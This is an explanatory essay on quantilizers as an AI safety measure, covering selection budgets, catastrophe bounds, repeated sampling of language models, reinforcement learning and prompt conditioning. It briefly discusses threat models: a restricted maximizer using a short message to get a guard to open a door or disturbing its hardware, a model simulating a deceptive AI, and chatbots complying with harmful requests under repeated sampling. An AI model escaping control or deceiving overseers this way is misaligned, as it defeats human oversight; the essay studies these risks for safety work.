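Suppose a laboratory is choosing which compound to test next in a dish, and the worst hidden cost is a wasted $1,000 test. A maximizer falls short of its best possible score by at most $1,000, and an imitator falls short of the average human score by at most k. A quantilizer between the two is worse than at least one of them. If the best compound looks much more promising than the average one, the laboratory should pick it.

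When hidden costs and benefits are both unbounded, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. Any other agent takes some action more often than the base distribution does and some other action less often. An adversary can put a huge hidden cost on the first action and a balancing hidden benefit on the second, which leaves the base average unchanged but makes the agent's expected loss as large as the adversary likes. This case arguably fits an agent that acts freely in the world for years, since even small choices can then have large effects. MIRI's announcement mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

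Carey's negative results concern expected value. The limit of c/q on the probability of catastrophe still holds, because a probability is never negative and no hidden benefit can cancel it. For someone mainly worried about a disaster that kills a billion people, the results therefore matter less than they first appear to. They matter more to someone who wants the system to do good on balance.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly objected that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost can be arbitrarily large. Jermyn agreed and doubted that useful bounds exist. Taylor's theorem needs a bound only on the average hidden cost, but nobody can learn that average from a sample of ordinary size. An action with a probability of one in a trillion and a hidden cost of 10 trillion adds 10 units to the average, and the sample will almost certainly not include it. Counting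 catastrophes avoids the problem of unlimited costs by treating all catastrophes as equally bad, though c is still hard to estimate.

### Many decisions

The theorem covers a single choice. Suppose a trader sells heavily on one day in ten, independently of other days. He will sell heavily ten days in a row about once in 10 billion ten-day periods. If a quantilizer with q = 1/10 chooses each day's trades separately, and its objective favors selling, it will sell heavily every day. Heavy selling on any one day is only ten times likelier than it was for the trader, but ten days of it in a row is 10 billion times likelier, and that might crash a market that could withstand one.

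A series of n quantilized decisions can make a sequence of actions up to (1/q)^n times likelier, so the bits of selection from each decision add up. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games for this kind of reason.

How much selection is safe depends on whether harm builds up across decisions. Suppose an assistant makes one decision a day for a year, with ε at 1 percent. If a combination of decisions can cause a catastrophe, and a year of human decisions has a one in a billion chance of causing one, the 23 bits must cover the whole year. That leaves 0.06 bits a day, so the assistant can discard only the worst 4 percent of its options each day. If only single decisions can cause catastrophes, and each human decision has a one in a billion chance of causing one, the risks add. The assistant then has 14.7 bits a day, enough to keep only the best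 1 in 27,000 options.

If n decisions are linked, each gets 1/n of the selection budget, but if they are separate, each gets the whole budget less log2(n) bits. The same arithmetic applies to research that needs many ideas. For the nanosystem that needs twenty one-in-ten ideas, a quantilizer that selects for each idea with q = 1/10 uses a total of 66 bits. If harm can build up unseen from one idea to the next, the limit on risk is 10^20 times the base rate. If people check each step, and any catastrophe would have to come from a single step, the limit is 20 × 10 = 200 times the base rate per step. The budget therefore depends more on whether a hard problem can safely be divided into modest steps than on how improbable the finished solution looks.

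A quantilizer can also choose a plan for the whole year at once. The factor 1/q then applies only once, however long the plan is. But the base distribution must now consist of whole plans, which take far longer to generate and judge, and the plan can't respond to events unless it contains instructions for doing so.

### Targeted impact

Taylor's paper includes a variant meant to ease the tradeoff between safety and power. According to MIRI, designers require the quantilizer to have low impact only in a restricted domain, and may then get a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximization. A water utility, for example, might want a design that transforms its city's water supply, which is a large impact, while requiring low impact on everything outside the plant.

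Jermyn wrote in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that he could not follow the argument that this variant improves on ordinary quantilization. It seemed to him to produce the same algorithm, because the discussion of it ends with the same condition. He added that he was probably missing something.

On one reading consistent with both accounts, the algorithm stays the same and only the guarantee changes. The factor 1/q applies to any kind of harm, including harm within the restricted domain. If other safeguards, such as an engineer inspecting the plant, deal with the remaining harms, the designers can use a smaller c in the budget formula. Reducing c a thousandfold this way allows about 10 more bits of selection. On this reading, the gain comes from the safeguards and depends on how well they work.

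Jermyn concluded more broadly that the more powerful a quantilizer is, the more dangerous it is. This is right about the limits, since no outcome, good or bad, can become more than 1/q times as likely. But the actual probabilities need not rise together. When an objective selects for success and catastrophes are unrelated to success, successes become 1/q times as likely and catastrophes become no more likely.

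One reader of Jermyn's post expected the statistical penalty from filtering to be fairly unimportant compared with the possibility that the base distribution was never safe. Jermyn worried that, with enough samples, a language model might produce a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. Both concerns raise c in the budget formula. If one draw in 10,000 is a disaster of this kind, a quantilizer with ε at 1 percent has a budget of 6.6 bits.

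### What the samples cost

A quantilizer built by sampling needs about 1/q draws per answer. Suppose generating and scoring one page costs a tenth of a cent. Using the 23-bit budget then takes 10 million pages and costs $10,000, which is cheap for an important problem. A 40-bit task takes 1.1 trillion pages and costs $1.1 billion. If scoring a page means running a laboratory experiment, even 23 bits is infeasible.

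The guarantee also holds for sampling. If a system draws N options from γ and returns the best, the chance that it returns a given action is at most N times that action's probability under γ, because the action must be among the draws. This is the same inequality as before, with N in place of 1/q. Sampling is slightly less reliable, though. When N = 1/p, the sample contains at least one success only about 63 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent takes three times as many draws, or 1.6 more bits.

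The guarantee applies only if the draws come from the trusted distribution. Carey notes that in practice a quantilizer has a sample of demonstrations, and that a program trained to imitate the best of them only approximates the selected distribution. He tested the method on three simulated tasks, including a pinball video game for which he had 380 recorded plays. The top 1% of those is about four recordings, and 380 is too few to pick out the top 0.01%.

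### A maximizer with a short message

A 2021 post on LessWrong argues that a quantilizer with q = 2^-n performs about as well, on any goal, as a perfect maximizer that can output only n bits. The post assumes a base distribution of random bit strings, read as computer programs or other instructions.

The best strategy that fits in n bits makes up about 2^-n of the base distribution, because a random string begins with exactly that strategy's bits about one time in 2^n. A quantilizer with q around 2^-n therefore keeps only strategies that score at least as well as that one.

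In the other direction, a fixed recipe for generating pseudo-random draws can produce a numbered list of strategies. About one entry in every 2^n belongs to the top 2^-n of the distribution, so a list a few times 2^n entries long almost certainly contains one. Stating its number takes about n bits, plus a small fixed amount to specify the recipe. A maximizer that can output slightly more than n bits could therefore name a strategy as good as the quantilizer's typical choice.

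The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were dissatisfied with the idea. That conclusion does not hold for a trusted base distribution. Suppose the numbered list consists of proposals drawn from a model of trustworthy researchers, and the maximizer chooses a number between 1 and 10 million. However cleverly or maliciously it chooses, it can only pick one of those 10 million proposals, and the chance of a catastrophic one is at most 10 million times c. If the maximizer instead used the same 23 bits to send a message in English, it could write nearly 40 characters by Shannon's lowest estimate of 0.6 bits per character, enough to tell a guard to open a door. The safety of a short message depends on what it can refer to, and the theorem covers only messages that pick from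 the list.

A quantilizer and a maximizer that perform equally well can also carry different risks. A superhuman maximizer restricted to outputting a number might still affect the world in other ways, for instance by disturbing the hardware it runs on. A quantilizer that draws samples and ranks them contains no superhuman maximizer unless the ranking program is one.

The comparison is most useful for estimating how hard a task is. Suppose a trusted team could complete a project if a perfectly informed adviser answered 23 yes-or-no questions along the way. If the team flipped coins for the answers instead, it would get all 23 right about once in 8 million attempts, so the success probability p is at least one in 8 million under a base distribution that includes such guesses. Conversely, if p is one in 8 million, an adviser could identify a successful attempt in a numbered list of the team's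 own possible attempts with about 25 yes-or-no answers. So a critic who says a pivotal act lies 40 bits beyond a 23-bit budget is claiming that trusted people could not carry it out even with 60 perfect answers to questions about their own ideas.

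## How often language models succeed when sampled many times

For problems where a computer can check the answer, researchers have had language models attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times. The results are the nearest thing to a direct measurement of the success probability p, with the language model as the base distribution. Nobody can measure p this way for a pivotal act, because that would require drawing a million plans and counting the ones that work.

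### Ten thousand tries at one problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment, tested models of the time on five sets of problems: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F), programming contests (CodeContests), and real bugs in published software (SWE-bench Lite). The researchers sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, or 250 at each software bug, where one attempt is a long session of reading and editing code. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt solved it.

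| Model | Problems | Solved in one try | Solved in many tries | log2(tries) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% in 250 | 8.0 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% in 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% in 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% in 10,000 | 13.3 |

The last column lists the bits of selection available in each experiment. With eight bits, the share of software faults that DeepSeek's model fixed more than tripled, passing the 43 percent that the best system of the day managed in a single attempt. Even with c at one in a million, a quantilizer allowed a 1 percent risk of catastrophe could apply this much selection. Brown and colleagues also mention AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, whose results kept improving up to a million tries per problem, or about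 20 bits.

These percentages are averages over problems with widely varying success rates. If the 7.1 percent of contest problems that Gemma-2B solved account for nearly all of its successes, its success rate on them averages about 1 in 355, or 8.5 bits. Its rate is probably close to 1 in 10,000 on the hardest of them, and lower on most of the other 93 percent.

The figure for Pythia-160M needs some caution because the MATH checker examines only the final answer, and a very weak model that produces 10,000 answers will get some right by luck. Brown and colleagues graded 105 worked solutions that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model, to correct answers on the school problems, and found the reasoning sound in over 90 percent. The contest figures are more reliable because programs rarely pass the tests by luck.

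Within one family of models, the curves of problems solved against tries had similar shapes and differed mainly in where they started. If a larger model solves as many problems in 10 tries as a smaller one solves in 1,000, it also needs about a hundredth of the tries to reach other numbers of problems solved. A better model therefore saves a roughly constant number of bits, 6.6 in this example.

### Why the last problems take so many tries

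If each try at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k. When p = 1/100, every 69 further tries halve that chance. But once a model has solved most of a set of problems, the share still unsolved shrinks far more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^−b for some constant b, which is called a power law.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. Suppose half the problems in a set have p = 1/10 and half have p = 1/10,000. After 100 tries, the model has solved practically all of the easy half and about 1 percent of the hard half. Very hard problems soon make up almost everything left unsolved, even if there are few of them. The paper proves that the unsolved share follows a power law in the number of tries if the density of problems at very small values of p also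 follows a power law, and, under mild conditions, only then. Each halving of the unsolved share then takes 1/b more bits. If b were 1/3, cutting the unsolved share from 10 percent to 1.25 percent would take 9 more bits, or 512 times as many tries.

They tested this explanation on Pythia models attempting 128 MATH problems and on leading chatbots that testers had repeatedly asked to comply with 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the permitted number of tries. It had no very hard cases, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law, as the explanation predicts.

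An experiment with n tries cannot measure success rates below about 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the whole distribution of success rates, matching the number of problems whose rates were too low to measure. On artificial data, this estimated b with about a tenth of the error of the usual method. The method can suggest how many MATH problems would need 20 bits, but it does not apply to problems outside the set, and there is no benchmark of pivotal acts.

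Repeated failure on a single problem supports only a weak conclusion, as did the failed search for a pivotal act. After n failures, the chance p that one attempt succeeds is probably below 3/n, because a p of 3/n would produce n failures in a row only about 5 percent of the time. For each contest problem that a Pythia model failed 10,000 times, p is probably below 3 in 10,000, so solving it probably takes at least 11.7 bits of optimization. The failures set no upper limit on the number of bits.

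The checker may also be wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of the school problems within 10,000 tries, and Brown and colleagues found that the answer key for that one was wrong. Of 122 contest problems that came with Python solutions, 35 had tests that rejected a solution listed as correct. For 11.3 percent of the software faults, the tests gave different results on the same program.

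### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Contest problems, software faults and formal proofs come with a program that checks each attempt. For the word problems, Brown and colleagues also tried to pick the right answer without the answer key, using either the most common answer or a reward model, a program trained to score answers. On MATH, raising the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. Over the same range, the picking method that improved most went from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

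Voting fails on the problems that matter most here, because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand tries never wins a vote. The reward model could have done better, but it also stopped improving at around 100 tries. In a quantilizer's terms, the 10,000 draws offered 13.3 bits of selection, but voting and the reward model benefited from only about 6.6. The remaining draws didn't improve the results, and each one raised the upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

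People had also solved all of these problems before any model tried them. A language model is trained on the writing of people who solve such problems, and its training data may include some of the same ones. It has neither advantage on an open scientific question, and often no program can check its answer. The measured values of p are therefore likely to be higher than those for comparably difficult unsolved problems.

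### Whether training reaches further than sampling

Most language models now start as a base model, trained only on text, and then go through reinforcement learning. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. If reinforcement learning only raises the probability of answers that the base model already gives occasionally, a quantilizer that samples from the base model could find them too. But the quantilizer would miss any answers that reinforcement learning can produce and the base model has practically no chance of giving.

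*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try, but as the number of tries rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained counterpart within 128 tries. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain these results. Yue and colleagues found at least one sound worked solution for 24 of the 25 school problems that the base model solved less than 5 percent of the time.

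Later work on a smaller scale supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters, giving only its most likely answer, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The paper reports that the base model solved all 29 within 64 random tries. Its average success rate on one try was already 23.5 percent, so training had supplied about two bits of optimization. Much of the gain from short training came from formatting, although longer training modestly improved reasoning.

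*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses neither further training nor a checker. Its goal is to sample each response with probability proportional to the fourth power of its probability under the base model, which favors responses that are likely as a whole. The method approximates this by generating a passage, rewriting it from a random point onward, and keeping the old or new version based on how likely each is. It repeats the rewriting step about ten times per stretch of text. On 500 MATH problems, a base model with 7 billion parameters improved from 49.6 to 74.8 percent correct, compared with 78.5 percent after reinforcement learning. On programming tasks, the method scored 57.3 percent and the trained model 53.7 percent. The method generated nearly nine times as much text as ordinary sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) lists several refinements of it.

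*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) popularized the opposing view. It reported that reinforcement learning expanded a model's abilities on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles made of letters laid out in two dimensions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) built a cleaner test. It turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a small programming language that could not have been in any model's training data, with 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles of one type. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of them in 128 tries.

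Rewarding only complete solutions did not work, because there were no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues then rewarded programs for a while by the share of test cases they passed, before going back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100 percent.

Zero successes in 128 tries shows only that p for each puzzle is probably below 2.3 percent, which corresponds to at least 5.4 bits of optimization. But if each of the 100 test puzzles got 128 tries, the 12,800 failures put the average p below about 1 in 4,300, so training probably supplied at least 12 bits. Partial credit let each round of training select mildly among the current model's attempts, and the next round started from the slightly improved model. Over many rounds, these small selections enabled the model to solve puzzles it would almost never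 have solved by luck.

### What the 2026 experiments favor

Several experiments from 2026 explain why ordinary training reduces the range of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) examines problems that a base model usually misses but would probably solve within 256 tries. For these problems, the paper sets p, the chance of success on a single try, between about 0.2 and 10 percent, or between 9 and 3.3 bits. Training typically uses eight tries per problem. If p is 1 percent, all eight fail 92 percent of the time, and the correct solution gets no reinforcement. Training on easier problems also makes the model's responses less varied, so the rare correct solution may disappear before it is ever rewarded. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the losses occurred on these problems, as Zhou had predicted.

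Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, made a related calculation. If a model solves a problem in one of eight tries, its estimated chance of success per try is 1/8, and its chance of success within 256 tries is practically 1, so more training on that problem can't extend what the model is able to solve. On two difficult benchmarks, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised average success on one try from 37.3 to 37.7 percent but lowered success within 256 tries from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

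In one study, training only on problems with no success in eight tries raised success within 256 tries above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. The model had no correct attempts to learn from, but the scoring made its wrong attempts less likely and so made others more likely. Ordinary training let the model solve some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 tries, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. A problem missed in all 256 tries could still plausibly have a success rate of up to about 1.2 percent per try. If training raised a problem's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the problem would look newly solvable, even though the base model could have solved it with 10 bits of selection.

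Outside help had a larger effect. In GRPO, the most common training algorithm of this kind, a problem that the model fails on every try contributes nothing to training, because the algorithm scores each attempt relative to its group's average. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave their models worked solutions to about twenty problems at or just beyond the edge of their ability, followed by ordinary training, and repeated this three times. Across five models, success within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary training alone lowered it by 0.5 points. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a similar approach that combines the model's own reasoning with expert solutions before reinforcement learning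 begins. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that a model could solve a wider range of problems after learning from a stronger model's worked solutions.

These results mostly support Yue and colleagues' claims about ordinary training, and Sun and colleagues' claims about what training can do with partial credit or solutions from another source. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, takes a similar position and argues that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to the task. The models in the 2026 experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently.

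The dispute is partly about what it means for an answer to be "in" the base model. A language model gives every possible text some probability, and Yue and colleagues remark that even random sampling from the vocabulary would produce a correct solution after astronomically many tries. The question is therefore how many bits of selection it takes to get the answer out. Most of the problems in these experiments take about 8 bits or fewer, while the robot puzzles take more than 12 and could take far more.

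### What a trained model loses

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 256 tries. Returning the best of 256 attempts makes a disastrous output at most 256 times as likely. Training the model until it solves the problem on the first try sets no such limit, because the updates change parameters that affect all its other responses, and nobody can compute how much more likely a disastrous one has become.

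Karan and Du's method has no cap either, although it involves no training. Suppose a model gives one stock reply a probability of one in a billion and spreads the rest evenly over a million billion other replies. Raised to the fourth power, the stock reply's probability becomes 10^-36, while the other replies' probabilities add up to 10^-45. A sampler that drew replies exactly in proportion to these values would give the stock reply almost every time, about a billion times as often as the model did. The actual program makes so few rewrites that it would rarely come across the stock reply, but this practical limitation does not guarantee a cap.

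The success rate of a frontier model in 2026 is not an estimate of p for people, or for a model of people, because developers put frontier models through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Taylor's theorem still holds if such a model serves as γ. But c is then the trained model's own probability of catastrophe, and the fact that people very rarely do something terrible is no longer much evidence about it.

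Base models are still available for this purpose, and their developers still measure them by repeated sampling. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one such model, notes that results vary substantially between samples and that the worked examples in the prompt can change scores considerably, so p depends on the prompt as well as the model. The report also mentions a "reasoning stage" in the model's development, which suggests that even a model with "base" in its name may not closely match plain human writing.

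### Catastrophes too rare to count

Counting works for p only because a few thousand tries are enough for most benchmark problems. It quickly becomes impractical for the catastrophe probability c as c gets smaller. By the 3/n rule, showing that c is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion draws without a catastrophe. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the probability of an event that never appears in the sample.

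*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate how often a rare event occurs in very small language models given artificial sets of prompts. The event is that the model's most likely next token is a particular one. One approach is to search for prompts that trigger the event and then correct for the search. If the search makes such prompts a million times as common as they naturally are, and the event then occurs in one draw in a thousand, its natural probability is about one in a billion. Another fits a curve to the model's internal values on ordinary prompts and estimates the event's probability from the far end of the curve.

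Wu and Hilton compared methods for estimating the probabilities of events that occur between one in 100,000 and one in a billion times, where each method could run the model about 65,000 times. The average error was 6.5 to 6.9 for a method that always guesses the same probability, 3.8 to 6.1 for the curve-fitting methods, and 2.2 to 3.3 for the searches. The methods thus worked on events up to about 14 bits rarer than simple counting could measure with the same number of runs, though only for one token at a time.

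*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how search and curve-fitting methods both fail. For the rarest events, the search often finds no trigger and the estimate drops to zero, which is the most dangerous mistake a safety test can make. The curve-fitting methods tend to overestimate because a model's internal values are extreme more often than the standard curves allow for.

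The same work estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, using a score for how close each output comes to the event. The first level is the score that a tenth of outputs exceed. One then generates many outputs above that level, sets the next level at the score that a tenth of those exceed, and so on. If the event lies beyond the ninth level, its probability is about one in a billion, and estimating it takes some thousands of outputs per level instead of billions in all. This works only if outputs show measurable signs of approaching the event. A plan for cheap desalination with one fatal flaw might score as harmless at every level, and the flaw might appear only once somebody builds the plant.

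Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied broader kinds of behavior, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They estimate how likely the model is to misbehave in response to each test question, then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add questions. The trend is regular enough to forecast the worst case for up to about a thousand times (10 bits) as many questions as they tested. A test with a million questions could thus help forecast the worst case among a billion, if users ask the same sorts of questions as the testers.

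A quantilizer would need a forecast of this kind for draws from γ, and any error in the forecast would carry over directly to the guarantee. Underestimating c by a factor of 100 makes the selection budget look 6.6 bits larger than it is.

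## Asking a generative model for excellent work

Returning the best of a thousand samples can get good work out of a language model, but it takes a lot of compute. Most users instead describe the work they want. For example, Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* includes a prompt that introduces the writer as a good and extremely capable person who wants to accomplish the task. Researchers call this conditioning, because it restricts the model to outputs that fit a description. If such a prompt raised the success probability p from one in a million to one in a thousand, the critics would be wrong, at least for that task, to say that p is tiny under every base distribution people could trust.

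### Conditioning is a form of quantilizing

Suppose engineers scored many seawater proposals, and a developer trained a model on the proposals and their scores. A user could then ask the model for a proposal that scored in the top 1 percent. If the model had learned the distribution perfectly, it would produce only proposals in the top 1 percent, each 100 times as likely as it would be without the request. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 does the same, apart from how it treats ties at the cutoff.

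A commenter on Jermyn's post made the same point about models trained on recordings of a video game that include the rewards. Conditioning such a model on a reward in the top 5 percent of those seen so far is enough to make it a quantilizer. Web pages seldom include scores, but a page that says the research it presents won a Nobel Prize gives a model similar information.

The equivalence extends to descriptions that aren't scores. Let E be any description, and let P(E) be the share of the base distribution that fits it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the new probability of an output a:

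γ(a given E) = γ(a) × P(E given a) / P(E)

Since P(E given a) is at most 1, conditioning on E makes no output more than 1/P(E) times as likely. Taylor's theorem therefore also applies to requests, with P(E) in place of the q used for rankings. A request for something true of one page in a thousand can use up to 10 bits of the selection budget. Asking avoids generating about a thousand pages to find one that fits, but the guarantee is no stronger than it would be for that search.

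By the same formula, a long prompt is less alarming than Carey suggested when he treated the prompt's probability as q. His limit is right for the worst case, but nearly all of a long prompt's improbability comes from its exact wording. If that wording is no more likely to come before a catastrophic reply than before any other, it doesn't change the probability of catastrophe.

### What a request does to success and catastrophe

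Adding up the new probabilities over all successful outputs, and then over all catastrophic ones, gives

p given E = p × P(E given success) / P(E)

c given E = c × P(E given catastrophe) / P(E)

Take a task with p at one in a million and c at one in a billion, and let E be "a leading expert on desalination wrote this page", which is true of one page in a thousand. If experts wrote every page that contains a working process, the request multiplies p by 1,000, a gain of about 10 bits. The effect on c depends on how many of the catastrophic pages experts also wrote:

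| Successes written by experts | Catastrophes written by experts | p after the request | c after the request | Successes per catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (no request) | (no request) | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1,000,000 |
| All | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10,000 |
| All | All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
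| 1 in 10 | All | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 100 |

P(E) cancels out of the last column, so no matter how rare experts are, the ratio of successes to catastrophes improves only if E is more likely given success than given catastrophe.

Asking for talent may well fail this test. Few amateurs could engineer a pandemic, so a request for a brilliant virologist raises the odds of both a vaccine and an accident. Jermyn gives the example of a model playing a biologist whose very beneficial technology happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. He adds that this risk comes with giving people more capabilities and is not specific to AI. Asking for signs of care should work better. For example, a design that passed a two-year trial under a strict coastal regulator is much more likely to be good than disastrous.

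But a user can only ask for a page that reports such a trial. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to get useful work from models that predict text, gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote a generic essay that began by denying that any single solution exists. When the title also described the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI alignment group, the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. The paper notes that nobody can tell from this whether the report was the model's best attempt.

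False labels reduce the gain. If nine other pages in a thousand are falsely labeled as the work of a leading expert, the label is true of only one in ten pages that have it. P(E) is then 1 in 100, and the request multiplies p by 100 instead of 1,000. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests training on text with genuine web addresses and dates attached, so that a user can specify a reliable source, not just a page labeled as reliable.

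All the probabilities in the formula come from the model. A model that can't distinguish a workable membrane from a merely plausible one will describe either in an expert's voice. Experts' pages may contain working designs a thousand times as often as other pages do, but that doesn't help unless the model has learned what makes the designs work.

### Agents asked for a high score

Software agents that learn from recorded play offer a cleaner test, because every recording has a known score. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained the type of network used in language models to predict an agent's next action from the preceding moves and the total reward still to come. To get good play, they asked the network for a high total.

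On four Atari games, the agents trained on 500,000 recorded moves, 1 percent of an earlier agent's practice. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional player gets 100. On Breakout, the agent asked for a high total scored 267.5, and one that imitated all the recordings equally scored 138.9. On Pong, the scores were 106.1 and 85.2. On the other two games, the difference was within the variation between training runs.

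"Decision Transformer" also tested imitating only the top 10, 25 or 40 percent of the data, ranked by score, which is effectively quantilization. On most simulated robot tasks, asking for a high score did about as well as the best cutoff. For a hopping robot trained on mediocre recordings, asking for a high score earned 67.6, imitating the top tenth earned 65.9, and imitating everything earned 63.9. So the two methods agree in practice as well as in theory, at least for selection of around three bits.

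*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for these agents, in which the probability of choosing an action is its recorded probability multiplied by how many times likelier the requested score is after that action than on average. The paper proves that the method finds a nearly optimal strategy when actions have nearly predictable results, the user requests the right score, and the recordings include that score often enough.

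Their counterexamples show how the method fails without these conditions. Suppose one button always pays 99 cents, another pays a dollar 1 percent of the time and otherwise nothing, and the recorded players press each button half the time. An agent asked for a dollar will always press the second button, because only that button has ever paid a dollar, and it will earn one cent on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that in an unpredictable environment, requesting a high score favors actions with a small chance of a very good result over actions that do well on average. A model asked for the plan of someone who made a billion dollars may similarly describe a reckless bet that usually fails. A quantilizer has the same problem if it ranks plans by their actual outcomes instead of their expected outcomes.

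Rarity is a separate problem that arises even when every action has a predictable result. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, an agent learns the better first move only by requesting a score so rare that the number of recordings needed grows tenfold with every two additional steps in the task, reaching about 10 billion for a task of 20 steps. In a simulation, they recorded a point drifting at random around a plane, with a reward in the middle and a penalty in a ring around it. Almost no recording ended with a positive total, and agents trained to follow requested scores never achieved a positive total. When the reward instead increased gradually toward the middle, the same agents did well.

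The agents also generally can't combine the good opening of one recording with the good ending of another, though methods that estimate the value of each step separately can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions later variants built to overcome this problem, including Elastic Decision Transformer. An agent with this limitation would be of little use for a discovery that depends on joining two insights no one person has had together.

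*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the formula to several scores at once, with a target for each. A user could ask for both high output and a good safety record, and this kind of request can improve the ratio of p to c.

### Beyond the best examples

Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the method is fundamentally limited by the best recordings in its data. The main evidence against this comes from Seaquest, one of the four Atari games, where Chen and colleagues report that they could request a higher total than any recording had reached. They take this as a sign that the agent can sometimes extrapolate, but its average score was 2.5 on a scale where a professional gets 100. Exceeding recordings of very poor play is weak evidence that a model could exceed the best human scientists.

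*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that training places no constraint on what an agent does when someone requests a score far above anything in its data. The safety limit of 1/P(E) also fails to carry over to such requests, because it holds only for a model that follows Bayes' rule exactly, and nothing in training makes a model do so where there are no examples. The guarantee therefore covers only requests within the range of the data, which yield roughly the best work already there. Beyond that range, both the quality of the work and the risk are unknown.

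### Expert personas

Telling a language model that it is an expert is the equivalent of requesting a high score. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine models and 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model and the type of persona, expert personas did not do significantly worse than no persona on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. Clear improvements were much less common, reaching at most 37 percent of the tasks, when Llama-3.1-70B was given the persona of an expert in the specific subfield. Gemma-2-27b with a very narrow specialist persona got worse on 22 percent of the tasks and improved on half as many.

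The models also reacted to irrelevant details. Giving the persona a name or a favorite color lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Under the formula, a favorite color should have no effect because it is equally likely whether or not the answer is right, so these models were not simply updating on evidence about the author.

Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* tested six models. Expert personas lowered their accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and longer personas did more damage. On open-ended requests, a detailed persona improved the ratings in five of eight categories, including writing and reasoning. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* used 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles, and found that the effect of a persona varied widely between types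 of question. On conceptual questions in finance, law, science and technology, a plain prompt did better.

Personas can affect safety as well as skill. In the six-model study, telling a model to act as a safety monitor raised its refusal rate for harmful requests by up to 17.7 percent on one test. This is some evidence that a well-chosen description can lower c, although refusing a user's harmful request is much easier than noticing a hidden flaw in a plan.

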